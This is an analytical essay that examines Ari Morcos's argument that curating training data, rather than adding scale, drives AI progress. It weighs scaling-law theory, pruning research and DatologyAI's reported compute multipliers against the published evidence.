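# Ari Morcos's argument that data quality, not raw scale, drives AI progress

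## What Morcos claims and how he came to it

Ari Morcos, a former research scientist at DeepMind and Meta, runs DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. He argues that developers can multiply the value of their computing power by choosing and improving the data they train on. He considers adding more unselected data and computing power a poor way to improve models.

This work is called data curation: selecting, balancing, rewriting, mixing and ordering training data. His case for it makes three claims, each requiring different evidence. The first is that curation gets better results from a given budget. The second is that it changes how fast performance improves as the budget grows. The third and boldest is that curation matters more than scale for AI progress. A company could prove the first claim without settling the other two.

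### Scaling laws in brief

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts a very large body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions have a smaller error, called the loss. Compute is the amount of calculation involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so doubling either the amount of text or the size of the model roughly doubles the compute.

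Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that the loss falls predictably as these quantities grow. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted power laws to the results. When data is the bottleneck, the loss is proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the number of tokens, so ten times the data reduces the loss by roughly 20%. Reducing it by another 20% takes a hundred times the original data, and halving it takes about 1,500 times the original. The loss falls even more slowly with compute, where the exponent is about −0.05, so ten times the compute reduces it by about 11%.

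Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

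The formula they fitted is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the minimum loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself, and more data shrinks only the last term. Morcos's argument starts from the fact that neither this formula nor the earlier one has a term for how good the tokens are.

### From architectures to data

Morcos trained as a neuroscientist, and he has described trying to teach mice to count so that he could analyse the activity of thousands of their neurons. According to AI Engineer's conference profile *Ari Morcos*, he finished his Harvard doctorate in 2016, worked at DeepMind until 2018 and then spent five years at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. For most of that time he looked for better inductive biases, the assumptions designers build into a model to help it learn from less data. Then, around 2020, several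 of his own papers led him to conclude that "all that really matters is the data", as he told the hosts of Latent Space's podcast interview *Better Data is All You Need* (2025).

His example is *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), an image-recognition paper he co-wrote. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. A vision transformer has no such assumption and can relate any patch of the image to any other. Morcos and his colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by starting ten of a transformer's twelve layers in a convolutional state. Each attention head, a unit that picks which patches to draw on, started with one fixed neighbour, so nine heads together imitated a three-by-three filter. A gate on each head then let training undo this arrangement if the data favoured another.

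As Morcos retells it, this head start helped a great deal below about 500,000 images, faded, and past about a million turned "mildly harmful". The paper bears out the fading. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared ConViT with DeiT, an ordinary vision transformer, on different fractions of ImageNet, a labelled set of roughly 1.3 million images:

| Share of ImageNet | DeiT accuracy | ConViT accuracy | Relative gain |
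|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | 37% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 24% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 12% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 5% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 2% |

The gain never turns negative. Full ImageNet was also the largest dataset in the comparison, so the paper has no evidence about what happens well beyond a million images. The models learned from human labels, whereas Morcos remembers self-supervised learning, which doesn't use them. The closest result to a reversal is in an appendix, where, without the gates, the convolutional start helped early in training but the ordinary transformer later overtook it. The amount of data was fixed in that experiment, however. The advantage also grew with the size of the model, which fits poorly with the idea that built-in assumptions stop mattering at scale. Morcos may be thinking of another paper from those years.

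His slip matters less than the design of the experiment. d'Ascoli and colleagues varied the number of images but not their quality. Their result is evidence that more data can replace clever architecture, which believers in scale also think. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that a transformer's shape matters little compared with its size. The d'Ascoli result gives no reason to think that choosing images works better than adding them.

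Morcos reached that idea for more practical reasons. He reasoned that if architecture was no longer worth his time, he could either make chips faster or work on data, and he was not a hardware engineer. He also found that with data, knowing why an example helps or hurts nearly always leads to a better dataset. In his earlier work, by his own estimate, he had written about thirty papers that explained why a model was good or bad, and only three or four that used the explanation to make a better model.

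In September 2023 he founded DatologyAI with Bogdan Gaza and Matthew Leavitt, another ConViT author. The company has raised $11.65 million in seed funding, a $46 million Series A that Morcos announced in *DatologyAI raises $46M Series A* in May 2024, and a $100 million Series B that PYMNTS reported in *DatologyAI Raises $100 Million to Build Enterprise AI Models* (2026). It sells data curation, which its website calls "the single most impactful lever to improve model performance". Morcos therefore has a financial interest in people accepting his argument, and most of the largest figures supporting it come from his own company. He has also openly said that the company's blog posts don't give enough detail to reproduce the results, because the know-how protects the business.

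### The argument in five premises

Across his interviews and talks from 2024 to 2026, the argument comes to this:

1. Models "are what they eat". DatologyAI opened its launch post of February 2024 with the phrase. Morcos gave an example at about the same time on the Infinite Curiosity Pod's *Algorithmic Data Curation*: train a model on 4chan, a notoriously crude message board, and the output will sound like 4chan. Hardly anyone would dispute this. But it establishes only that data shapes behaviour, and a developer whose data is already decent wants to know how much there is to gain by improving it.

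2. Standard scaling laws treat all data as equal. "All these scaling laws assume that all data is created equal," Morcos said on Latent Space in August 2025, and he called this insane, given that "garbage in garbage out" is about the oldest adage in computer science. He is right about the formulas, which count tokens and nothing else. He is less fair to the people who fitted them. Kaplan and colleagues trained on web pages to which Reddit users had linked, and kept only links with at least three points of "karma" from other users, so a crude quality filter came before the first measurement. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that larger, high-quality datasets would play a key role in any further scaling. It would be more accurate to call the laws descriptions of what happens when a developer adds more of the same. Better data could well change the numbers, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt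 to replicate the Chinchilla result, cites one finding of that kind: with higher-quality data, the best number of tokens per parameter goes down.

3. Returns diminish because each new example teaches less. Anyone can read diminishing returns off the curve. Morcos offers a cause. As a dataset grows, he argued on the Infinite Curiosity Pod in early 2024, the odds that the next example holds something new go down, and they go down at the same rate as the gains in performance. The quantity he has in mind is marginal information gain, meaning how much a model learns from the next example given what it has already seen. He told Latent Space that he and his co-authors had proved the connection for perceptrons, which are about the simplest neural networks there are. For large language models it is an extrapolation.

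4. Selecting data can stop the decline. If each example taught as much as the one before it, the loss would come down much faster than a power law allows. Morcos rests this on a 2022 paper about pruning datasets, from his time at Meta, which he calls the foundation of the company. "You can change the exponent," said Morcos (2026), in *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. The prize would be large. With an exponent of 0.19 in place of 0.095, ten times the data would cut the loss by 35% and not 20%, and the advantage would widen with every further increase.

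5. Data is "the most under invested in area of research relative to its impact", as Morcos put it on Latent Space in August 2025. He blames history and prestige. Until about 2019 researchers mostly trained on labelled sets such as ImageNet. Labels were scarce, a human had looked at every item, and competitions took the dataset as given. Self-supervised learning has a model predict one part of its data from the rest, so it removed the need for labels and with it the floor under quality. Cleaning data nonetheless kept its reputation as grunt work.

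The evidence for underinvestment is mostly his own experience at DeepMind and Meta, along with what people on other companies' data teams tell him. He offers no measure of the investment or the impact, and the leading labs keep their data work secret, so an outsider can't easily check. He concedes that industry has valued the work more than academia has. In the early-2024 interview he even said that customers had needed less persuading than he expected, and that they doubted whether anyone could do it automatically. Underinvestment also wouldn't establish that curation matters more than scale. It concerns where the next dollar or researcher should go, and a field could spend far too little on data while scale still accounted for most of its progress.

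### The bitter lesson, applied to curation

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saw a pattern in the history of AI in which general methods that exploit more compute and data end up beating methods with human knowledge built in. He called this "the bitter lesson." It naturally appeals to people who believe in scale, but Morcos accepts it too. "The bitter lesson for me was very bitter," he said in Imbue's *Ari Morcos, DatologyAI*, a 2024 interview, because he had spent so long working on the kind of hand-built assumptions that lose to more general methods.

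He extends the lesson to curation. He thinks researchers mostly can't tell good training data from bad, though they like to think they can. When the host of the Infinite Curiosity Pod asked what most people fail to grasp about curation, he answered, "humans are bad at it." One reason is that nobody can read trillions of tokens. The more interesting reason is that the value of an example depends on everything else in the dataset. A person who reads one accurate summary of *Hamlet* will rate it highly, with no way of knowing that the dataset contains ten thousand others.

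Morcos also points to DataComp-LM, an open academic project on filtering web text. He said on Latent Space that graduate students who had spent two years on the project could not predict better than chance which documents its filter would keep. This shows that people's judgments differ from the filter's choices, but the filter's choices are better only if they lead to better models.

Morcos and the advocates of scale draw on the same lesson, but they want to spend compute on more training, while he wants automatic methods to choose the training data. On the same podcast, he wondered whether curation methods that still depend on human guidance repeat the mistake the lesson warns against.

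### How the emphasis moved

Morcos's premises have stayed much the same since 2024, but his reason for urgency has changed. In early 2024 it was runaway cost. He told the Infinite Curiosity Pod that predictions of a future GPT model costing $100 billion or a trillion dollars came from people who naively extended the scaling curves. He proposed small, specialised models instead, which he expected to be more reliable. They are also cheaper to run, which matters more as a product gains users. The Chinchilla calculation finds the best model for a fixed training budget but doesn't include the cost of running it afterwards.

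On Latent Space in August 2025, Morcos cited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 as examples of "the failure of the mega models". He accepted that lawyers might have restricted Llama 4's training data, as one theory held, but thought the difficulty of continuing to scale explained more of the failure. He bet against trillion-parameter models as the next frontier, and expected that within about three years most of the models that most people use would have fewer than ten billion parameters. Two disappointing releases are weak evidence for a general claim about scaling, since a model can disappoint for many reasons, and the models that came after them are a better test.

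In his 2026 talk, Morcos focused on the scarcity of compute. He told the audience that prices for Nvidia's H100 chip had risen about 40% from their low at the end of 2025, that reasoning models use eight times as many tokens as other models, and that Google had capped Meta's use of Gemini for lack of capacity. He argued that if nobody can get enough compute, people should get more out of each unit. The "compute multiplier" measures this gain. It is the compute needed to reach a given score with baseline data, the dataset that the curated one is compared with, divided by the compute needed to reach the same score with curated data.

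This version of the argument rests on fewer assumptions than the one from 2025. It doesn't depend on GPT-4.5 or Llama 4 having failed, or on scaling having stalled. Much of the shortage he describes comes from people running models, and a multiplier is useful to a company with a hundred thousand chips as well as to one with a hundred.

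## What "data quality" means and whether it can change a scaling law

Morcos judges the quality of an example by its marginal information gain, which depends on the rest of the dataset and on what the model is for. On the Infinite Curiosity Pod, he gave the example of code that doesn't compile. It is poor training data for a model that writes code, but some of it may be needed to train a model that debugs code. The usual signs of quality can also mislead. Morcos told Latent Space that the number of stars users give a project on GitHub, the code-sharing site, doesn't predict whether its code will help a model.

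Measuring the gain exactly would mean training the model with and without each example, which nobody can do for billions of examples, so curation methods use proxies for it. Most of Morcos's methods start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an existing model produces for each image or document. Similar items get similar lists, so a program can look for clusters that contain too many items.

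### Duplicates, redundancy and bad data

Morcos would remove three kinds of data, of which semantic duplicates are the easiest to deal with. They carry the same information but differ in their pixels or characters, like a product photo that two online shops have each cropped and recoloured. Software that looks for matching pixels or text misses them, and training rarely requires more than one copy.

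Excess redundancy is harder to deal with, because some redundancy is useful. Photos of two golden retrievers in different parks overlap a great deal, but a model that had seen only one golden retriever in one setting might not recognise another. How much overlap to keep depends on the concept, which Morcos illustrates with elephants and dogs. Nearly all elephants, Asian or African, are grey and wrinkled, with floppy ears and a trunk, so a model needs few pictures of them. Dogs come in hundreds of breeds, with different shapes, sizes and coats. Keeping equal numbers of each would either waste compute on elephants or leave the model with too few pictures of dogs. Morcos pointed out to Imbue that the web doesn't supply the right proportions either.

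A curation program has to find concepts such as "dog" and "elephant" in unlabelled data, then estimate how complicated each one is. Morcos called this "the billion dollar question". He co-wrote an attempt at an answer, *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (Kamal, Rusak and colleagues, 2024), which groups images and captions into concepts by their embeddings and uses the complexity of each group to guide the pruning.

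The third kind is bad data, and here Morcos's case is weaker. He says that it takes many good examples to offset a single bad one. In labelled data, a bad example is one with the wrong label. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023), which Morcos co-wrote, acknowledged that it is much less clear what counts as bad in unlabelled data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested the idea by adding junk to 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some of the junk was random strings of letters, and some was real documents with the words shuffled. Models with 15 million parameters got worse. Models with 330 million parameters and enough training did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. Random strings did little harm to large models.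 But both kinds of junk are easy to tell from ordinary prose, and Mohri and colleagues allow that false statements in good prose could still do damage.

### Do scaling laws treat all data as equal?

Morcos's second premise was that scaling laws treat all documents as equally useful. On Latent Space he said more technically that the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws assume "IID data", meaning each example is an independent random draw from the same source. This version is correct, but it is a different claim. A random sample from a mixed pile contains roughly the same share of good and bad documents whether it is large or small, so a formula can predict the loss from the number of tokens even if some documents are more useful than others.

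The data behind scaling laws wasn't raw, either. *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023), another paper that Morcos co-wrote, describes it as random samples of web text that had already gone through simple filters and the removal of near-duplicates. For example, the developers of Gopher, the model that Chinchilla outperformed, filtered out repetitive pages, according to Mohri and colleagues, and removed near-duplicates, according to Abbas and colleagues.

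*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) says that existing scaling laws generally assume data "of fixed quality". Because these laws hold the data mix constant, they don't predict what happens when someone improves it, which leaves room for Morcos's argument.

### A constant gain or a larger exponent

Better data could affect a scaling law in two ways. Suppose the loss is L = A·D^(−ν), where D is the number of tokens and ν is the exponent. In the first, each curated token is worth m ordinary ones, so the loss becomes L = A·(mD)^(−ν). This shifts the curve but leaves the exponent the same. With m = 2, a developer needs half as many tokens to reach any given loss, whether it would otherwise need a billion or a trillion.

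If curation raises the exponent from ν to some larger ν′, the gain grows with dataset size D. If the two curves cross at D₀, the curated data are worth (D/D₀)^(ν′/ν − 1) times as much ordinary data. For example, if curation raised Kaplan's exponent of 0.095 to 0.12, curated data would be worth about 1.8 times as much ordinary data at ten times D₀, and about 6 times as much at a thousand times D₀. Below D₀, curation would do harm, and at a tenth of D₀ a curated token would be worth only about half an ordinary one.

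A single comparison isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A developer who matches a baseline with half the tokens has measured m at one value of D. To show that the exponent has changed, the developer has to measure m at several values of D and find that it grows with D.

### How pruning could beat a power law

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, made the theoretical case that it can. Morcos, one of its senior authors, rests his claim about exponents on this paper. It studies the perceptron, which draws one flat boundary through the space of possible inputs and answers yes on one side and no on the other. A "teacher" perceptron with a fixed boundary labels random inputs, and a "student" has to find the boundary from these examples. Pruning then works like this:

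1. Train a first student, the probe, briefly on the whole pool.
2. Measure each example's margin, which is its distance from the probe's boundary. Examples with a large margin are easy and those with a small margin are hard.
3. Keep a fraction f of the pool, choosing the hardest examples.
4. Train a new student on what is left and measure its error.

With randomly chosen examples, the error falls in proportion to 1/α, where α is the number of examples per parameter. This is because once the student's boundary is close to the teacher's, most new examples land far from both, where the student is already right. Only examples near the boundary help, and a random draw includes fewer and fewer that the student would get wrong.

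Sorscher and colleagues measure information as the drop in uncertainty about the student's weights. With random data, the information from each new example falls towards zero as a power law. If pruning gets harsher as the pool grows, the kept examples stay close to the boundary, and the information levels off at one nat (about 1.4 bits) per example. The error can then fall at least exponentially, meaning each further batch of the same size cuts it by at least the same factor.

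When data are scarce, the student does better with easy examples instead. Hard examples show the fine detail of the boundary, and a student that hasn't yet learned roughly where the boundary is will overfit to them. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from hard to easy examples when they trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photos.

The exponential result holds only if the developer keeps an ever smaller share of an ever larger pool. If the developer always keeps the same fraction, the error drops quickly at first but then returns to the old 1/α law, so the lasting benefit is a constant gain. With invented numbers, a developer might keep half of 20 million examples at first, then have to keep a tenth of 200 million to double the training set. This saves training compute but uses up raw data faster.

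The ranking also has to be accurate. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, pruning a large pool to less than 24% of its size brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Below these limits, the error follows a power law again. Only a probe that matches the teacher exactly has no such limit, and that probe has already learned what the student is meant to learn.

### What happened on real images

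Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On all three, the best combinations of pool size and pruning beat the power law they had fitted to unpruned data. On SVHN, scaling eventually followed a power law when they pruned with a probe trained for only four passes over the data, but not when they used one trained for 40 passes.

These are real signs of faster scaling, but only over a short range, since even ImageNet, the largest dataset, is small compared with web data. The theory predicts a fast early drop even with an imperfect ranking, followed by a return to the power law. A short curve that bends downwards could therefore reflect either a lasting or a temporary change.

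The practical gains were modest. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking ImageNet's images, and only a few could discard much of the set without hurting accuracy. Their own method was one of the better ones. It groups the images' embeddings into clusters and removes the images closest to each cluster's centre, which should be the most typical and so the most redundant. It needs no labels, and it let them drop about 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy. Every method made rare classes rarer, so they had to rebalance the classes to keep accuracy up. They expected larger gains on web data because people had already curated ImageNet by hand.

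### The case against

Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, prove limits on methods that score each example separately and keep the best-scoring fraction. Such a method discards everything from the low-scoring regions, however large the pool is, so the model trains on a different distribution from the one it will be used on. For binary classification with a flexible enough model and scores that depend on the labels, they prove that there is always some fraction below which pruning does worse than random selection, and more data doesn't fix this. In practice, they say, the problem appears when a developer keeps 30% or less of the data, the range that was supposed to produce the faster scaling.

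In their simplest experiment, the labels are partly random, so a point that should nearly always be a "yes" is occasionally a "no". If the developer keeps only the examples with the largest errors, these unusual labels remain and the normal ones are removed. With 20% of the data left, regions that had been mostly "yes" became mostly "no". In Sorscher's theory, the teacher never mislabels anything, so a hard example is always useful, but in real data a hard example may just be mislabeled.

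The proof doesn't cover everything Morcos does. The harshest theorem doesn't apply to scores that ignore labels, like the cluster method, but under a more general theorem every such score still fails on some kind of data. The proof doesn't cover deduplication at all, because whether an example stays depends on its neighbours and not on a score of its own. Ayed and Hayou also propose using some of the budget, 10% in their example, for random picks from the rejected data and giving these picks extra weight. This removes the guaranteed failure, but they don't claim that it reliably beats random selection or a power law.

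Morcos doesn't claim to have proved that the perceptron result carries over to language models, and other theories explain the exponent differently. Sorscher and colleagues cite several theorists who trace it to the dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways examples vary. On this view, learning is like filling a space with points. In d dimensions, the gaps between D points shrink as D^(−1/d), which is slow when d is large. *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws* sketches a derivation that gives an exponent of 2/d, although its author later withdrew that argument.

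If the space-filling picture is right, it weakens the exponent claim. Even perfectly spaced points leave gaps that shrink as D^(−1/d), so removing redundancy would bring only a gain of a constant factor. Doing better would require extra knowledge of where the useful examples are, which the perceptron's probe provides.

### From ImageNet to the web

At Meta, Morcos and his colleagues next tried the easiest part of the programme, removing semantic duplicates, on much larger datasets. SemDeDup embeds every item, sorts the embeddings into thousands of clusters and compares items only within a cluster, since comparing every pair would take far too long. When several items are closer together than a chosen threshold, it keeps only one.

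Abbas and colleagues ran the deduplication method on LAION-440M, a set of 440 million images with captions from the web. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. They then trained models to match images with captions. Removing 37% of the data did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet. Removing half lowered it by 0.47 percentage points and halved the training time. Deduplication added about 1% to the cost of training.

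The gain on text was much smaller. On C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, SemDeDup saved 10–15% of the compute. C4's creators had already removed repeated three-sentence passages, so SemDeDup had fewer duplicates left to remove. The method's measured benefit is therefore much larger when the baseline data is messy.

D4 was the larger test on language models. Tirumala and colleagues started with web text that had already been filtered and deduplicated in the ordinary way. They removed semantic duplicates, clustered the remaining documents again and dropped the most typical ones, keeping a quarter of the original pool. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion of the selected tokens, needed 20% fewer updates to reach the same perplexity (a form of the loss on unseen text) as one trained on randomly chosen tokens. Its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was also 2% higher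 by the end of training.

Selected data made the models worse at predicting ordinary web pages but better at predicting instructions and answers. This fits Morcos's view that quality depends on the task, and it means a single loss figure can hide a trade-off.

D4 doesn't show a changed exponent. Training with it took 20% fewer updates, a 1.25-fold gain, the same as on ImageNet. Tirumala and colleagues report that the gain grows with model size, but after accounting for the compute used to select the data, they projected savings of only 20% for a 65-billion-parameter model and 22% for a 175-billion-parameter model. Some of that growth comes from selection taking up a smaller share of the compute in a bigger training run. They also kept a quarter of the pool at both of their larger model sizes, and according to the 2022 theory, keeping a fixed fraction brings back the old exponent.

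Other developers have since found plenty of similar redundancy. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes applying SemDeDup's approach to video, which removed about 30% of the training data. In web text, *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that ordinary deduplication left clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, with as much as 99.96% duplication inside a cluster. It also warns that a fixed similarity threshold discards useful technical documents near the cut-off, so developers still have to work out how much redundancy to keep.

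### Does curation change the exponent in language models?

Subramanyam and colleagues added data quality, Q, to the Chinchilla formula, making it L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ). Q ranges from just above 0 to 1, where 1 means clean and representative data, and γ sets how much quality matters. Raising Q has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed number, and it does not change β, the exponent on data. They trained translation and language models on three amounts of data at seven levels of added noise, and the formula predicted the loss well. They also cite a 2022 study of machine translation by Bansal and colleagues, in which moderate noise shifted the curve without changing its exponent.

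This favours a constant gain, but adding noise to text doesn't test the effect of redundancy. Corrupting 10% of the tokens affects the same share of a small dataset and a large one, whereas redundancy, on Morcos's account, gets worse as a dataset grows. If so, Q would fall as D rises, and removing the redundancy would be worth more at larger sizes.

Contrary to Morcos's prediction, Mohri and colleagues found that the benefit of filtering shrank with scale and then became a loss. They made five filtered versions of their 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, keeping between 2.1% and about 50% of it. They then trained models of different sizes for as long as training helped, repeating the data where necessary. The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six sets at low compute but the best at high compute, and the curves crossed earlier for larger models.

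The experiment puts filters at a disadvantage, though, because the strictest one left about 14 million tokens, which the models had to read repeatedly. Sorscher's theory instead assumes that the pool grows faster than the set a developer keeps and that fresh examples never run short. A fair test of Morcos's claim would be to train language models of several sizes on pools that grow this way, keep a smaller fraction each time, and check whether the multiplier rises.

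## How large the compute multiplier is and how it is measured

A clean way to measure the compute multiplier is to train the same model separately on baseline and curated data, then count the tokens the curated run needs to match the baseline run's final score. Because the model size is fixed, compute is proportional to tokens, so the multiplier is the baseline run's total token count divided by the curated run's count at that point.

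DatologyAI's first results for text show how much the answer depends on the baseline. DatologyAI's *Technical Deep-Dive* (2024) describes how the company curated RedPajama, a public imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model. It trained models with 2.7 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens from each of several datasets and averaged their accuracy over 15 benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. In the 5-shot version of the test, the model sees five solved examples before each question. In the 0-shot version it sees none. The curated data scored 60.5% in the 5-shot test, against these baselines:

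| Baseline dataset | 5-shot accuracy | Lead of curated data | Multiplier (5-shot) | Multiplier (0-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 52.0% | 8.5 points | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.4% | 6.1 points | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| DCLM | 56.1% | 4.4 points | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The curated run passed RedPajama's final score after about 23.4 billion tokens, compared with 180 billion for the RedPajama run. That is a multiplier of 7.7, or 87% less compute. Passing DCLM's score took about 53 billion tokens, so the multiplier drops to 3.4. DataComp-LM built the DCLM dataset by keeping the top-scoring 10% of web documents. Anyone can download it, and switching to it from RedPajama closes nearly half the gap between RedPajama's score and DatologyAI's.

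The multiplier also depends on the type of test. Moving from 5-shot to 0-shot raises it over RedPajama but lowers it over DCLM. In a shorter announcement of the same results, DatologyAI gives both 2.8 and 3.3 as the 5-shot multiplier over DCLM, so the decimal places mean little. The results also depend on scale. In the smallest setting, with 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the curated data did about as well as DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational.

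The multiplier also depends on the score both runs have to reach. A 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% after 60 billion curated tokens, while the same model reached only 51.1% after 600 billion tokens of RedPajama. At a target of 53.1%, the multiplier is more than ten. Morcos's company says on its website that better data "raises the ceiling", but a single run that stopped at 600 billion tokens can't show where the ceiling is.

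RedPajama is a weak baseline, and DatologyAI acknowledges that it was consistently among the worst of the six public datasets the company tested. But DatologyAI first removed exact duplicates from RedPajama, which cut it from 1.2 trillion tokens to 774 billion, and it argues that its customers' data is usually in a similar state. For those customers, a multiplier of 7.7 may be about right, but a developer with a good filter should expect one closer to 3.

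In 2025 the company claimed to match DCLM about 12 times faster, more than three times its figure from the year before. Its main 2025 paper on synthetic data doesn't include DCLM as a baseline, so it doesn't test the claim.

### The four steps

Morcos divides the company's work into four steps:

1. Clean. Simple rules remove junk, such as documents that are only ten characters long. A program then removes training text that overlaps with benchmark questions. The rules did little for RedPajama, whose makers had already applied similar ones.
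2. Curate. Classifiers score documents for quality, and embeddings help to find redundant ones. The program balances topics and gives more weight to documents that resemble the tasks the model is meant for.
3. Create. Selection usually leaves too little data, so a language model rephrases the best documents in many formats.
4. Compose. The developer decides how much of each source to use and in what order. For the multilingual models described in *ÜberWeb* (Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues, 2026), the share of non-English text rose from 5% to 10% and then 20% over three phases of training.

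The 2024 experiments tested a whole pipeline at once, so they don't show how much each step contributed. The company has since published separate experiments on rephrasing.

### Rephrasing and what it costs

One way to make synthetic data is to ask a large model to write something new, such as a textbook chapter on the laws of motion, using facts it has learned. In rephrasing, a model changes only the form of an existing document. Morcos's example is turning an article about a corporate takeover into a series of true-or-false questions. Because the facts come from the article, he argues, rephrasing avoids model collapse, the deterioration that can set in when models train on other models' output. It also lets a weak model prepare data for a stronger one.

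In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) tested BeyondWeb, the company's rephrasing system. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. In each synthetic mix, 60% of the tokens came from RedPajama and 40% from one synthetic dataset. Training on RedPajama alone gave an average score of 56.6% across 14 benchmarks. The average was 58.6% with Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories; 61.1% with Nemotron-Synth, which Nvidia made by rephrasing good web pages; and 63.7% with BeyondWeb.

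The BeyondWeb run matched RedPajama after 23.2 billion tokens and Nemotron-Synth after 66.2 billion, for multipliers of 7.7 and 2.7. The 7.7 happens to equal the 2024 figure but comes from a different experiment. The 2.7 is more informative because Nemotron-Synth also starts from good documents and is large enough not to run out. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on it almost three times. WRAP, an earlier rephrasing method also used as a baseline, started from ordinary RedPajama documents, while BeyondWeb started from a selected part of DCLM, so some of BeyondWeb's lead over WRAP comes from better source material.

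Smaller experiments, using models with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, help explain the gains. Plain summaries of web pages scored 46.7%, close to Cosmopedia's 47.1%, so much of the benefit of model-written textbooks may come from packing information into fewer words. BeyondWeb scored higher, at 50.4%. Maini and colleagues also compared rephrasing models from four developers. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores but produced the best training data, which makes it less likely that the gains come from knowledge the rephrasing model adds.

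All these multipliers leave out the compute spent on rephrasing. Generating a token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, and reading one takes about the same, compared with six for training on it. The BeyondWeb run used about 9.3 billion synthetic tokens to match RedPajama. If a model with 8 billion parameters did the rephrasing, and each source document was as long as its new version, producing those tokens would add roughly 27% to the run's compute and lower the multiplier from 7.7 to about 6.

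For a model with 1 billion parameters, the same rephrasing would take more than twice as much compute as the training. A smaller rephrasing model would reduce this, and Maini and colleagues found that one with 3 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 8 billion. A developer can also reuse the rephrased data in several training runs. But a small model trained once might gain little overall.

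### Images and other languages

Vision-language models answer questions about images. For *20/20 Vision Language Models*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built theirs by joining an existing image encoder to an existing Qwen3 language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained the combined model on 25 billion tokens. The baseline training data was about 10 million examples from MAmmoTH-VL, a public dataset. The curated data started from the same examples, and everything else stayed the same. On 20 benchmarks, curation raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 61.9% for the model with 1 billion parameters, from 53.8% to 65.5% for the one with 2 billion, and from 54.7% to 68.7% for the one with 4 billion. Morcos cited the 14-point gain for the 4-billion-parameter model in his 2026 talk.

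About two thirds of those 14 points come from four grounding benchmarks, in which the model has to point to an object or draw a box around it. The average gain on the other 16 benchmarks is about 6 points. The baseline was unusually weak at grounding. Its 4-billion-parameter version did worse at drawing boxes than its 1-billion-parameter version, and its scores varied widely from run to run. Joshi and colleagues checked whether a scoring quirk explained the improvement. At 2 billion parameters, the baseline placed the centre of its box correctly 70% of the time but drew a tight box only 15% of the time. Curation raised these figures to 91% and 70%. The improvement in grounding is therefore real, but a developer who doesn't need grounding would see less than half of the headline gain.

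The gain is also less robust than the average suggests. Joshi and colleagues lengthened the context, the amount of material the model handles at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000. At 2 billion parameters, the overall gain stayed at about 12 points, but the gain outside grounding fell from about 6 points to 3.

For multilingual text, Carranza and colleagues used stronger baselines: DCLM for English and FineWeb2, a filtered web collection, for 13 other languages. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one other language. Curating only the English half raised scores in the other language by 3.9% on average, and helped most in languages similar to English. Curating both halves raised them by 16.9%. These gains are relative, so a 16.9% gain would raise a score of 40% to about 47%.

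### Comparisons with other developers' models

Morcos's largest multipliers come from comparing his company's models with other companies' models, which differ in much more than their data. He said in the talk that the company's curated vision-language model, which has 4 billion parameters, roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B while using 145 times less training compute. According to Joshi and colleagues, it scored 68.7% to Qwen's 70.8%. Unlike the Qwen model, it had no post-training, the final tuning of a model's behaviour.

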